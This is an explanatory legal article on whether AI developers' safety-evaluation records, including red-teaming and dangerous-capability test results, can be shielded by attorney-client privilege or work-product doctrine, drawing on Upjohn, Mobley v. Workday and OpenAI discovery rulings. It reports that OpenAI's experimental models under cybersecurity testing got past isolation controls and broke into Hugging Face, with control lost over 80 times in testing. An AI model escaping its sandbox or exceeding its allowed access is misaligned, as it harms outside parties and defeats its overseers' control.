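# Whether AI Developers' Safety Evaluations Could Be Protected by Attorney-Client Privilege or Work-Product Doctrine

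## What safety evaluations produce and what the two protections cover

Attorney-client privilege and work-product protection are two rules of United States law that let a party to a lawsuit withhold certain records from its opponent. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks legal advice or a lawyer gives it. Work-product protection covers materials prepared in anticipation of litigation and is strongest for a lawyer's thinking.

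Companies that build AI models, such as OpenAI, run safety evaluations, which are structured tests for dangerous abilities, unsafe behaviour or weak safeguards. Courts have only begun to apply attorney-client privilege and the work-product doctrine to records of these tests. People who sue a developer will often want the results, which can show what the company knew about a model and when. Whether the company could refuse to hand them over depends largely on why its staff made each record and who received it.

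### How developers test a model

Testing starts during training, when engineers periodically save a copy of the model and run automated tests on it. Some of these are dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether the model could help someone cause severe harm, such as with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. In the simplest design, one program sends the model a few hundred questions and another grades the answers to produce a percentage score. Other tests give the model tools and a task, such as breaking into a mock computer network, and run it in a sandbox, a computing environment that engineers have tried to seal off from the outside world. Developers often switch off the filters and refusals that the public would encounter, because a refusal would hide the ability they want to measure. The training team reads the scores and may change the training in response.

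Before release, testers repeat this work on a nearly finished version and add red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model behave badly. *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* (Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke) lists techniques such as flooding the model with text, injecting malicious code and writing prompts to draw out inappropriate answers. Staff compare the scores with limits the company set in advance, and a committee or an executive decides whether to release the model, delay it or add safeguards.

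After an incident, staff pull the logs, work out what the model did and rerun tests to see whether a fix holds. OpenAI had to investigate such an incident in July 2026, when experimental models undergoing cybersecurity evaluations got out of its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI acknowledged in a report of 26 August that the models had bypassed its isolation controls, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The company also commissioned and published a separate independent report and notified the organisations affected, according to a spokesperson's statement quoted in Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026).

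Red-teaming done correctly leaves "a considerable paper trail", as Eichen and colleagues put it, and the same goes for the other tests. Practice varies between companies, but the trail usually includes:

- Prompts and test code. Evaluation engineers write these and store them where other engineers, often including the training team, can reach them. An outside testing firm keeps its own.
- Transcripts of everything the model wrote and did during a test. These go to the evaluation team, and hardly anyone reads them in full.
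- Scores, which reach the training team first, often on a shared dashboard, and later whoever decides on release.
- Chat messages and emails in which testers puzzle over an odd result or argue about whether a score is real. Everyone in the channel gets these, and sometimes a lawyer is in the channel.
- Reports that set out the method, the findings and the proposed fixes. Safety managers and the release committee receive them, along with legal and policy staff. The company may send a version to an outside evaluator or a government agency, or publish a summary.
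- Release memos, which recommend a decision and go to executives and sometimes the board.

Lawyers are on several of these distribution lists, but engineers and managers write nearly all of the records and would need most of them even if the company employed no lawyers.

### Who would demand the records

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. The state wants court orders to change how OpenAI operates, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and civil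 penalties that Xinhua puts at $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

Test records are relevant to both claims. Bonta alleges that the attack, which involved hundreds of AI agents over roughly two and a half days, was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its sandboxes and monitoring and broke its own internal policies. Scores and transcripts from earlier tests, and staff messages about them, would be obvious evidence of what OpenAI knew. OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press).

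On 30 September, before the suit began, California Attorney General Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a formal demand for information that an attorney general can issue without first suing. By his account, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI had meanwhile admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's summary of the complaint. If those figures are right, there are records of more than 50 incidents that the public does not know about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The episode is not evidence that OpenAI has claimed privilege over its tests, because Bonta's accusation about the redactions does not mention privilege,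 and companies also redact for other reasons, such as trade secrets or security.

A coalition of 15 other states called for transparency from OpenAI after the breach (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and Alabama issued a subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The Florida Attorney General had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, alleging that they pressed ahead despite knowing ChatGPT was dangerous. The Federal Trade Commission may also want records. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the commission was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers.

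Private plaintiffs may also seek evaluation results. Smalley notes that OpenAI faces several suits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to users' delusions, suicides or violent crimes. Investors could sue too. A shareholder who believed that a company's public assurances about safety had inflated its share price would want to compare those assurances with the internal scores. Eichen and colleagues expect opponents to look for proof that a developer knew of a flaw, especially if it ran the test and cannot show that it acted on the results.

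### How discovery works

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, part of *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, governs it in federal court. A party may demand any nonprivileged information that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, even if it would not be admissible at trial. Parties also send each other written questions and examine witnesses under oath in depositions.

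California's case is in a state court, which applies the state's own privilege law. A federal court also applies state privilege law when the claim rests on state law, but it uses the federal work-product rule. Eichen and colleagues consider the basic principles generally consistent across states. Details differ, including when a judge may read a disputed communication, so the federal rules are only an approximate guide to what would happen in the San Francisco court.

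Under Rule 26, a party that withholds a record as protected must expressly claim the protection and describe the record in enough detail for the opponent to assess the claim, without revealing the protected content. Parties usually do this with a privilege log, a table that typically gives each document's date, author and recipients, a short description, and the protection claimed. The federal rules do not strictly require a log, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Privilege Log Rules Are Here* (2025), but it remains the main way to comply. Since 1 December 2025, the parties have had to discuss at the start of discovery how they will describe withheld records. The judge may write the timing and method into the scheduling order, under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*. This early discussion matters for a developer with an enormous store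 of transcripts, because logging them one by one could take months and the two sides might agree to log them by category.

If the opponent challenges an entry, a judge decides. The party claiming protection must show that the record meets every element of the rule, usually with sworn statements from the people involved. If doubt remains, a federal judge can read the record privately, which is called in camera review. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang did this in the copyright litigation against OpenAI in New York, reading a sample of documents relevant to the company's deletion of two datasets of pirated books. Stein (2026) described her review in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* when ruling on OpenAI's objections to her order. An opponent who relies on an exception bears the burden of showing that it applies. The authors suing OpenAI invoked the crime-fraud exception, which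 removes protection from communications meant to further a crime or fraud, but they failed to show probable cause to believe it applied.

A record that neither rule protects may still stay out of public view. For good cause, a judge can order that confidential research "be revealed only in a specified way", for example to the other side's lawyers and experts alone. A developer worried that the questions in a biological-weapons test would leak could ask for such a protective order without claiming privilege. The opponent would still get the record and could use it in the case.

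### What each protection requires

Stein takes the elements of attorney-client privilege from the federal appeals court that covers New York. The communication must be between a client and a lawyer, the client must intend it to be confidential and in fact keep it so, and its purpose must be to obtain or provide legal advice. When the client is a company, courts let it share a privileged communication only with employees whose duties reasonably require them to see it. A legal memo posted to a company-wide chat channel could therefore lose its protection even if no one outside the company sees it. If all the elements hold and no exception or waiver applies, the opponent cannot get the communication, however great its need, although the underlying facts remain open to discovery.

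Under Rule 26, work-product protection covers documents and tangible things that a party or its representative prepares in anticipation of litigation or for trial. The representative can be a lawyer, consultant, insurer or agent. An engineer's test report could therefore qualify in principle even if no lawyer saw it, provided the engineer wrote it in anticipation of litigation. That condition is hard for routine testing to meet.

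This protection is also easier to overcome. An opponent can obtain ordinary work product by showing that it has a substantial need for the material and cannot get a substantial equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. Even then, the judge must protect the mental impressions, conclusions, opinions and legal theories of the party's lawyer or other representative. In some cases involving AI testing, the opponent's need is unusually easy to argue. A plaintiff can hire experts to test a model that is on sale, but not an early version that ran without safeguards on the developer's own computers and that the developer may since have deleted.

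Disclosure waives attorney-client privilege more easily than work-product protection. A company generally waives the privilege by showing a privileged communication to an outsider who does not share its legal interest, and Eichen and colleagues count voluntary disclosure to a regulator among the risks. A party usually loses work-product protection only by showing the material to its opponent or sharing it in a way that makes the opponent likely to see it.

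| | Attorney-client privilege | Work-product protection |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Confidential communications between client and lawyer for the purpose of legal advice | Documents and things that a party or its representative prepares in anticipation of litigation |
| How a party loses it | Disclosure to outsiders without a shared legal interest, or too wide a circulation inside the company | Disclosure to the opponent, or in a way that makes the opponent likely to see it |
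| Whether an opponent's need can overcome it | No | Yes for ordinary material; a lawyer's opinions and theories have much stronger protection |

### A hypothetical test result

Suppose a developer is preparing to release a new model. Its evaluation team runs a biological-weapons test, and the model scores 62%. The company's policy calls for stronger safeguards when a model scores above 50%. An evaluator writes a short report on the result and emails it to the training team, the release committee and an in-house lawyer.

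Later someone sues the developer, claims that the model helped an attacker, and asks for all records of biological-weapons testing. The report is plainly relevant, so to withhold it the developer must list it on the privilege log with its author, date and recipients. The plaintiff could use that list to argue against privilege, since two of the three recipients are not lawyers and both had a business use for the score. The developer would then have to prove each element of attorney-client privilege. Confidentiality looks easiest, because the report never left the company and everyone who received it had a reason to read it. It would be much harder to prove that the email's purpose was legal advice, because it also told engineers how their model was doing. If the developer claimed work-product protection instead, it would have to show that the evaluator wrote the report in anticipation of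 litigation. Even if it succeeded, the plaintiff could argue that it needs the report because nobody outside the company can rerun the test on the version that scored 62%.

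## Are test results facts or communications with lawyers?

Attorney-client privilege protects communications, and a score of 62% on a biological-weapons test looks more like a fact about a model. An email reporting the score to a lawyer, however, is a communication. A developer could also argue that when its lawyers design a test, the data and results are part of their legal work. Federal law is fairly settled on the email, but there is very little on tests designed by lawyers. The two closest rulings, both by magistrate judges handling discovery in larger cases, reached opposite conclusions.

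### The rule in Upjohn

The U.S. Supreme Court settled part of this question in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In January 1976, accountants auditing a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug manufacturer, found that it had paid foreign officials to win government business. Upjohn's general counsel, Gerard Thomas, consulted outside lawyers and the chairman, and the company decided to investigate. The lawyers wrote a questionnaire, which the chairman sent to every foreign general and area manager. In his covering letter, he identified Thomas as general counsel, referred to possibly illegal payments and told managers to treat the investigation as highly confidential. The managers sent their answers directly to Thomas. He and the outside lawyers also interviewed them and about 33 other officers and employees.

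Upjohn voluntarily reported some of the payments to the government. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) then demanded the questionnaires and interview notes, and Upjohn refused. A federal appeals court largely sided with the IRS. It applied the control-group test, under which an employee's words to a lawyer count as the company's only if the employee is senior enough to direct how the company acts on the advice. Most of the foreign managers would have failed that test.

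All nine justices rejected the control-group test. A lawyer has to learn the facts before giving advice, and in a large company the people who know them are often in the middle or at the bottom. These employees can also get the company into legal trouble, and they often have to carry out the lawyer's advice. The test was also unpredictable. One court had included assistant managers in a research department in the control group, while another had left out two directors of research. A junior engineer at an AI developer can therefore have a privileged conversation with the company's lawyer about an alarming transcript, even though the engineer has no say in whether the model ships.

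Chief Justice Burger wanted a general rule to replace the control-group test, but the Court declined to adopt one and relied on the circumstances of the case. On their superiors' instructions, employees had given company lawyers, who were acting as lawyers, information that top management did not have, so that the company could get legal advice. The questions concerned the employees' own duties, the employees knew why the lawyers were asking, and everyone kept the answers confidential. The evaluator's report on the 62% score also concerned the evaluator's own job and stayed inside the company, but nobody had asked for it in order to get legal advice.

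The appeals court had worried that a broad privilege would create a "zone of silence" around corporate affairs. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that the privilege covers only what the employee and the lawyer told each other. A witness can decline to reveal what he wrote to the lawyer, but he "may not refuse to disclose any relevant fact within his knowledge" just because he included it in the message. Upjohn had given the IRS a list of the employees its lawyers had questioned, and the agency had already interviewed about 25 of them. Getting the lawyers' files would have been easier, but the Court considered the IRS "in no worse position than if the communications had never taken place".

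### The model's ability, the score and the email

The developer's 62% result involves three things that are easy to confuse: what the model can do, the record of its score, and whatever the evaluator told the lawyer.

The model's ability to help with a biological weapon is a fact, so the developer cannot make it privileged. The plaintiff can try to prove it with any evidence available.

Engineers made the records of the score, including the dashboard entry, transcripts and graded answers, to measure the model. Forwarding copies to a lawyer does not protect the originals. If it did, a company could shield its entire archive by copying the legal department on everything. The plaintiff would get the dashboard entry even if the lawyer's copy stayed protected.

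Suppose the evaluator writes separately to the in-house lawyer, gives the score, and asks whether the company must notify anyone before release. That message, including the score in it, is a good candidate for privilege. At a deposition, the evaluator could refuse to say what they asked the lawyer but would still have to say what the model scored.

The email in the original example is harder to classify, because it went to the training team and the release committee as well as the lawyer. If it included a request for legal advice, a judge might let the developer black out that passage and order it to produce the rest. If the judge could not separate the legal and business parts, he or she would apply the primary-purpose test and decide which purpose was the main one.

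None of this settles whether test results are protected when lawyers request the test itself. Upjohn's subsidiary made its payments long before any lawyer asked about them, whereas a test score doesn't exist until somebody runs the test. If a lawyer commissions a test that nobody else at the company would have run, chooses the questions and keeps the answers within the legal team, the model's ability is still a fact. But the justices had no reason in 1981 to consider whether the measurement is also a fact that the company must hand over, or part of the lawyer's confidential inquiry.

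### Mobley v. Workday

A federal court in San Francisco took up that question in a case about hiring software. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than a hundred jobs through a platform that Workday sells to employers and was rejected every time. He claims that Workday's AI screening discriminates by race, age and disability. The suit has since become a nationwide collective action.

Laurel Beeler, a magistrate judge on that court, first considered the dispute over test records in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025). Mobley wanted Workday's internal data and audit documents, and argued that any privilege would cover communications about the data but not the data itself. Workday replied that the data was also work product because its lawyers had to curate it. Beeler asked both sides for fuller briefs.

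She ruled a year later, on 29 May 2026. By then the plaintiffs were asking for the data, code and results from Workday's bias tests, which check whether a tool treats groups of applicants differently. According to Favro in *AI Governance*, the tests covered three products. Candidate Skills Match compares an applicant's skills with a job's requirements, Spotlight does something similar with a candidate's whole application, and Fetch suggests people for open jobs. An in-house lawyer swore in a declaration that Workday ran the tests at its lawyers' direction to help them give legal advice, and that only people who needed the data, code and results for that purpose could see them.

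The plaintiffs relied on *Upjohn*. They argued that the material was ordinary technical work, because data scientists had written the code and regulations had dictated the test settings, and that a company could not make it privileged by attaching a lawyer to a data file. They also claimed that Workday's lawyers were giving business advice. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* sets out three ways in which the plaintiffs said Workday had waived the privilege, even if it applied: by promoting its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet", by failing to keep audit data from 2023 and 2024, and by giving Spotlight test data from 2023 to an outside auditor.

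Beeler agreed that the bias tests were relevant, though not the best evidence of discrimination. She still held that the data, code and results were all privileged, because Workday had shown "more than mere direction by its attorneys". She gave three reasons in the passage quoted in Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*: Workday had represented that its lawyers curated the data, that the overall purpose was legal advice, not business use, and that it had not submitted the data to a regulator. She accepted that the code was technical but did not think this mattered because the lawyers had guided the testing so closely.

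She answered the *Upjohn* argument by saying that the case concerned what employees told lawyers, not data that lawyers had selected. She found a closer match in *Suboh v. BellSouth*, a 2004 ruling by a federal court in Georgia that the raw data behind a statistical analysis was not privileged. Under that ruling, a lawyer's choices about what data to compile and how to organise and analyse it could be privileged, because they might reveal the lawyer's thinking. Workday claimed privilege over such choices, not over raw applicant records.

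Workday did not waive the privilege through its fact sheet either. It had told the public that it tests for bias, but Beeler held that mentioning "the mere existence of its bias testing outside of litigation" was not enough for waiver. Workday also had not argued in the lawsuit that its tools were unbiased. If it had used good results to defend itself while withholding the underlying data, the plaintiffs would have had a much stronger waiver argument.

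Beeler did order Workday to give the plaintiffs the reports it files with federal agencies on the make-up of its own workforce. Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring, so she considered the reports relevant to what Workday knew about possible disparities. PYMNTS, summarising an article by lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, adds that Workday had to produce the historical data underlying its bias audits, but the other accounts of the ruling do not mention this.

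On 12 June the plaintiffs asked the district judge, Rita Lin, to overturn the ruling. She refused on 24 June, calling the ruling "well-reasoned and not clearly erroneous or contrary to law", according to Houston Harbaugh. That standard is deferential, so Lin did not have to decide whether she would have ruled the same way. Other courts are free to disagree with both judges.

They might well disagree about the results. A list of selected data could reveal what worried a lawyer, but a bare result, such as that a tool recommended one group 20% less often than another, reveals much less. Beeler could perhaps have ordered Workday to produce the final figures without the code and data. The counterargument is that a figure means little unless the reader knows which applicants the lawyers compared, and a table of results organised by group, product and employer would show that.

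The reasoning is also a little unusual for attorney-client privilege. Courts usually protect a lawyer's private thinking as work product, and Workday made its 2025 argument about curated data under that doctrine. By accepting a similar argument under attorney-client privilege, Beeler gave the test records protection that an opposing party cannot overcome by showing need.

### The OpenAI spreadsheet and Slack messages

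Eight months before the Workday ruling, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected OpenAI's privilege claim over a spreadsheet that closely resembled a red-teaming record. OpenAI had withheld the spreadsheet, which contained prompts and its AI's outputs, in the New York copyright litigation. The company argued that employees and lawyers wrote the prompts after its in-house lawyers told them to work together on copyright compliance, and that the spreadsheet included requests for legal advice.

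On 1 October 2025, Wang held that the spreadsheet was a business document. According to Favro's *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information*, it was not marked privileged or even confidential, and it had no comments or entries from in-house lawyers. Two entries suggested contacting a lawyer, but they were not enough to protect the whole spreadsheet, or even to show that lawyers had shaped it.

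She took the same approach to emails and to messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reported that she rejected most of OpenAI's claims but protected passages containing actual legal advice.

| Records | What OpenAI had to produce | What stayed protected |
|---|---|---|
| Emails about training ChatGPT models | A general question between employees who were not lawyers | A passage repeating earlier legal advice |
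| Slack messages about technical issues and risks in models | Employees' discussion that neither reflected legal advice nor applied the law | Lawyers' advice on those issues and risks |
| Slack messages about model safety and training | Employees' remarks about ignoring legal advice and about waiting for a legal answer | Legal concerns raised by OpenAI's lawyers |
| A Slack channel for legal advice on copyright and products | Messages that neither sought nor gave legal advice | Messages that did |

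The safety messages show how narrow the protection can be. In one, OpenAI employees contemplated not listening to their lawyers, without saying what the lawyers had advised. In the other, they asked whether the lawyers had answered a pending question, but did not state the question. Neither message revealed legal advice or a request for it, so OpenAI had to hand over both. An opponent might find such messages more useful than the advice.

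OpenAI had set up the legal-advice channel on its general counsel's instructions, and it argued that this made everything in the channel privileged. Wang disagreed and judged each message separately, as she would have judged an email. She was equally unmoved by lawyers' presence in a discussion of deleting Library Genesis, an online collection of pirated books. Ten people took part, and the only contribution from a lawyer was to rename the channel from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear", according to the passage quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (2025). Wang held that the name change was not privileged and that most of the messages were "plainly devoid of any request for legal advice". (The legal advice about the deletions was a separate dispute, in which Stein held in February 2026 that OpenAI had not waived privilege.)

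Favro reconciles the spreadsheet ruling with Beeler's by pointing to the lawyers' roles. Workday's lawyers guided the tests and selected the data, while OpenAI's were involved only incidentally or not at all. This is a fair reading, and it fits Beeler's remark that direction alone would not have been enough. The rulings may also differ partly because the companies offered different evidence. OpenAI said that lawyers had helped write the prompts, but nothing in the spreadsheet supported this, whereas Workday had a detailed declaration explaining its files. Wang might not have protected Workday's code and data if she had looked for lawyers' comments in them and found none.

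Neither ruling binds the state court that is hearing California's case against OpenAI, since both judges were applying federal privilege law.

### Whether Mobley reaches dangerous-capability evaluations

*Mobley* is a weak comparison for routine testing, mainly because of who designs the tests and who needs the results. A developer that wanted to withhold its biological-weapons scores would still cite *Mobley*.

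Many of the design choices in a bias test are legal ones. Discrimination law determines which groups matter, and a lawyer advising on it has good reason to decide which applicants to compare. The questions in a biological-weapons test, by contrast, come from biology experts. An opponent who read them would learn which steps in making a weapon the experts consider difficult, but almost nothing about how the company's lawyers see its liability. A lawyer could approve the questions before the test, but that would be closer to the token legal involvement the Mobley plaintiffs complained about than to the curation the court protected in Beeler.

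Workday also shared its results only with people who needed them for legal advice. In the example, the training team and the release committee both need the 62% score, and if only the lawyers saw it, the company would lose most of the benefit of running the test. Once those teams have it, the developer can no longer claim, as Workday did, that the overall purpose was legal advice and not business use.

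It also matters which law the test was for. A large disparity between groups can itself be evidence of unlawful discrimination, so a company that wants to know whether its hiring software is legal has to measure disparities. No comparable rule makes a model unlawful because it scores 62%, and the 50% limit in the example is the developer's own. A lawyer might still need the score, for instance to advise on whether the company's public statements about safety are misleading, but could use the result of a test the company was going to run anyway.

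A statute that required the test would give the lawyers a specific law to advise on, but it might not help the privilege claim. Houston Harbaugh, a law firm whose employment lawyers mainly represent management, considers the Workday ruling a guide for defendants, but warns that rules pushing employers towards routine bias audits make it easier for a plaintiff to argue that an audit served a business purpose. The same argument would apply to a developer that tests every model because a law or its own published policy requires it.

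Beeler also relied on the fact that Workday had sent nothing to a regulator. The firm thinks Workday would probably have lost if it had prepared the material for a regulator, and cites *United States v. Richey* (2011), in which the federal appeals court covering California held that materials prepared for submission to the IRS were not privileged. An AI developer that writes up its test results for a government agency would face the same objection. A developer that keeps its results in-house avoids that objection, but still has to explain why engineers and executives were using them.

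*Mobley* better fits a narrower kind of test. Suppose that after the attack in the example, the developer's general counsel wants to know whether stronger safeguards would have stopped the attacker. The lawyer picks 40 of the attacker's conversations with the model, decides which safeguards to switch on, and asks two engineers to replay the conversations. The engineers report only to the legal team, which uses the results to advise on the company's liability. The lawyer's selection reveals which issues the lawyer thinks will decide the case, and the business did not ask for the test. The 62% score from before release would still be unprotected, because the company had already generated it for its own purposes.

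An AI developer could make a similar argument about its own bias tests if, for example, it sold a model for screening job applicants and its lawyers checked whether the model broke discrimination law. That would be very close to Workday's situation. A claim covering every safety evaluation that a lawyer requested would be much harder to defend, particularly after Wang's ruling on the spreadsheet.

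### What an opponent could still learn

A plaintiff who cannot get a privileged record can still question people who know about the subject. Under Rule 30(b)(6), a party in federal court can also require a company to name a witness to speak for it on listed topics. The company must prepare that witness to give the information reasonably available to the company. In the example, the plaintiff could ask whether the developer tested the model for biological-weapons ability, what the model scored, whether the score exceeded the company's limit, and who received the score. The witness could refuse to describe a request for legal advice or the lawyer's reply.

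A developer cannot satisfy the rule by sending a witness who does not know the answers. OpenAI chose an employee, Vinnie Monaco, for this kind of deposition, to testify on three topics about regurgitation (a model's repetition of text from its training data) and "Project Giraffe", which reportedly concerns guardrails to prevent it, according to Magistrate Judge Wang's *Opinion & Order re: Monaco Deposition* (2026). In March 2026 Wang found that Monaco was not properly prepared and that the pattern of objections, and the answers that followed, had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the examination, as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). She later ordered another three and a half hours of questioning, according to the same site's *Magistrate Judge Wang orders John Vincent “Vinnie” Monaco to sit* (2026).

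Depositions would reveal less about tests like Workday's. Because Beeler treated the results themselves as privileged, a lawyer would probably instruct a Workday witness not to reveal them. The plaintiffs could still ask which products Workday tested and when, and what employees had noticed about the tools in ordinary use. But they could not get the measurements by asking a data scientist instead of requesting the file. This protection is broader than in *Upjohn*, where the IRS could ask the managers about the payments directly.

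Records of ordinary use can partly fill the gap. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against regurgitation. OpenAI must remove information that could identify users, but the plaintiffs can then search the logs for copied passages themselves, regardless of what OpenAI's internal tests found. In a case about biological weapons, logs might show what the model told real users, but they would provide less evidence of a dangerous ability that nobody had yet tried to use.

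The plaintiff could also ask to test the model. Rule 34 of the federal rules lets a party ask to inspect and test electronically stored information that its opponent controls, so a plaintiff could ask the developer to run a stored early version under agreed security precautions. The developer would probably object to the cost and the danger. Even if the judge agreed, the plaintiff's experts would need suitable questions, tools and settings, and a different score would not prove what the developer had seen before release.

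The Workday plaintiffs needed applicants' records to repeat the bias tests, but Beeler held that Workday did not control its customers' data under Rule 34 and refused to make it hand the records over. The plaintiffs had already subpoenaed third parties for the data, some of which had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday.

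## When a record serves both legal and business purposes

The evaluator's email about the 62% score had a business purpose. If it also had a legal purpose, it would be a dual-purpose record. Most courts accept that attorney-client privilege can cover such a record, but they disagree about how important the legal purpose has to be. The disagreement would make no difference for most test records, but it could decide whether an opponent gets a release memo or a law firm's review of how the company handles safety.

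### The primary-purpose test and its rivals

Under the primary-purpose test, the privilege covers a whole record only if its main purpose was to get or give legal advice. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, adopted this test in a tax case, *In re Grand Jury* (2022). A grand jury investigating a company's owner had subpoenaed the company and the owner's law firm, and both withheld some documents. A district judge found that the main purpose of certain documents was tax advice, not legal advice, and held the company and the firm in contempt when they still refused to produce them. The judge had told the firm to black out any legal advice in documents that were otherwise about preparing tax returns, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report*.

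The company and the firm asked the appeals court to apply the work-product doctrine's more generous "because of" test to attorney-client privilege. A record passes this test if someone created it because of anticipated litigation and would not otherwise have created it in a similar form, even if litigation was not the main motive. The judges refused, partly because the two protections serve different purposes. Work-product protection lets lawyers prepare for a dispute without opponents taking advantage of that work, whereas the privilege encourages candid advice on any legal matter. The judges also feared that a "because of" test would lead companies to "add layers of lawyers to every business decision".

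The opinion's distinction between facts and advice applies well to test scores. The figures on a client's wage statement don't become privileged when the client gives them to a lawyer, but the lawyer's advice about what to claim on the tax return may be privileged.

The main alternative to the primary-purpose test comes from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Harry Barko, a former employee of the defence contractor KBR, alleged that it had defrauded the government by inflating costs and accepting kickbacks on military contracts in Iraq. He asked for the records of KBR's internal investigation. The district judge applied a "but for" test, under which a communication is privileged only if the company would not have made it but for the need for legal advice. The judge concluded that KBR had investigated to comply with defence contracting rules and its own policy, and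 ordered it to produce the records.

Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, rejected that test in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc.* (2014). He thought that finding the one primary purpose of a communication could be "an inherently impossible task" when its purposes overlapped. He asked instead whether legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of KBR's investigation, and had no doubt that it was. The privilege applied even though regulations required the investigation, KBR's in-house lawyers ran it without outside lawyers, and non-lawyers conducted many of the interviews. KBR also did not have to tell its employees explicitly that it wanted legal advice. Barko could still pursue the underlying facts, but he could not obtain KBR's investigation files.

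The Ninth Circuit saw merit in this reasoning but left open whether to adopt it. It thought the *Kellogg* test would change the result only in "truly close cases", such as when the legal purpose is just as significant as the business one. That may understate the difference, because a legal purpose can be significant without being as significant as the business one. A memo that is one-third legal advice might therefore pass the *Kellogg* test but fail the primary-purpose test.

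*Kellogg* would also help a developer whose own policies, or sometimes the law, require it to test its models, because Kavanaugh held that a requirement to investigate does not defeat the privilege. But KBR's legal department was investigating a specific allegation of fraud, whereas a routine biological-weapons test starts without any allegation and is run by people who report to a research or safety manager. Even under *Kellogg*'s more generous test, the developer would still have to show that someone wanted legal advice.

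### The Supreme Court's one-sentence dismissal

The U.S. Supreme Court agreed on 3 October 2022 to review the Ninth Circuit's ruling and heard argument on 9 January 2023. Two weeks later, in *In re Grand Jury* (2023), it dismissed the case in a single sentence as "improvidently granted", which means that the Court should not have agreed to hear it. The justices gave no reasons and left both appeals courts' rulings in place.

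At oral argument, Levin, the lawyer seeking a broader test, said a communication could be privileged in full even if its nonlegal advice far exceeded its legal advice. Several justices pressed him on this, SCOTUSblog reported, and Justice Elena Kagan asked him to comment on "the ancient legal principle, if it ain't broke, don't fix it". In SCOTUSblog's assessment, a broader test would be more predictable and easier to apply but would also keep more records secret.

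CCBJ's *Supreme Court Fumbles Attempt to Define Privilege Standard* says the Court should at least have ruled out the "but for" test that the district judge had used against KBR. It also notes that the government's lawyer opposed a broader test but told the justices that "we completely agree with the result" in *Kellogg*. So there was little dispute that a company can investigate suspected fraud through its lawyers and keep the files privileged. The disagreement was mainly about everyday documents that mix legal and other advice, and AI developers produce many of those.

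### Polaris and the safety audit

A Minnesota case about off-road vehicles is closer to a developer's situation than the tax case or the Iraq contracts case, because it concerned a safety review led by lawyers. In April 2016 the manufacturer Polaris recalled 133,000 of its RZR vehicles because they could catch fire. The next month the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal regulator, told Polaris it was investigating whether the company had reported the problem as the law required. The commission warned of possible enforcement action, including "reasonably anticipated litigation".

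That same month Polaris hired the law firm Crowell & Moring to audit its safety processes and policies. Cheryl Falvey, a former general counsel of the commission, led the work. In August 2016 the firm gave senior management and the board a 32-page report, with every page labeled as protected by both attorney-client privilege and the work-product doctrine. A year later Colby Thompson, who had been seriously burned when his RZR caught fire, sued Polaris. The company handed over the report by mistake during discovery, found out only when Thompson's lawyer tried to use it at a deposition, and demanded it back.

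The trial court had appointed a special master to handle discovery disputes. The special master read the report privately and refused Polaris's request, finding that most of the report was business advice about promoting safety and calling it an "operational audit". The trial court agreed, and Polaris eventually took the dispute to the Minnesota Supreme Court.

McKeig (2021), in *In re Polaris, Inc*, adopted the primary-purpose test for Minnesota under the name "predominant purpose". Justice McKeig's majority opinion rejects the *Kellogg* version in a footnote because Minnesota courts apply the privilege narrowly. It tells judges to consider five factors:

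- the purpose of the communication
- its content
- its context
- who received it
- whether legal advice runs through the whole document or a judge can black it out

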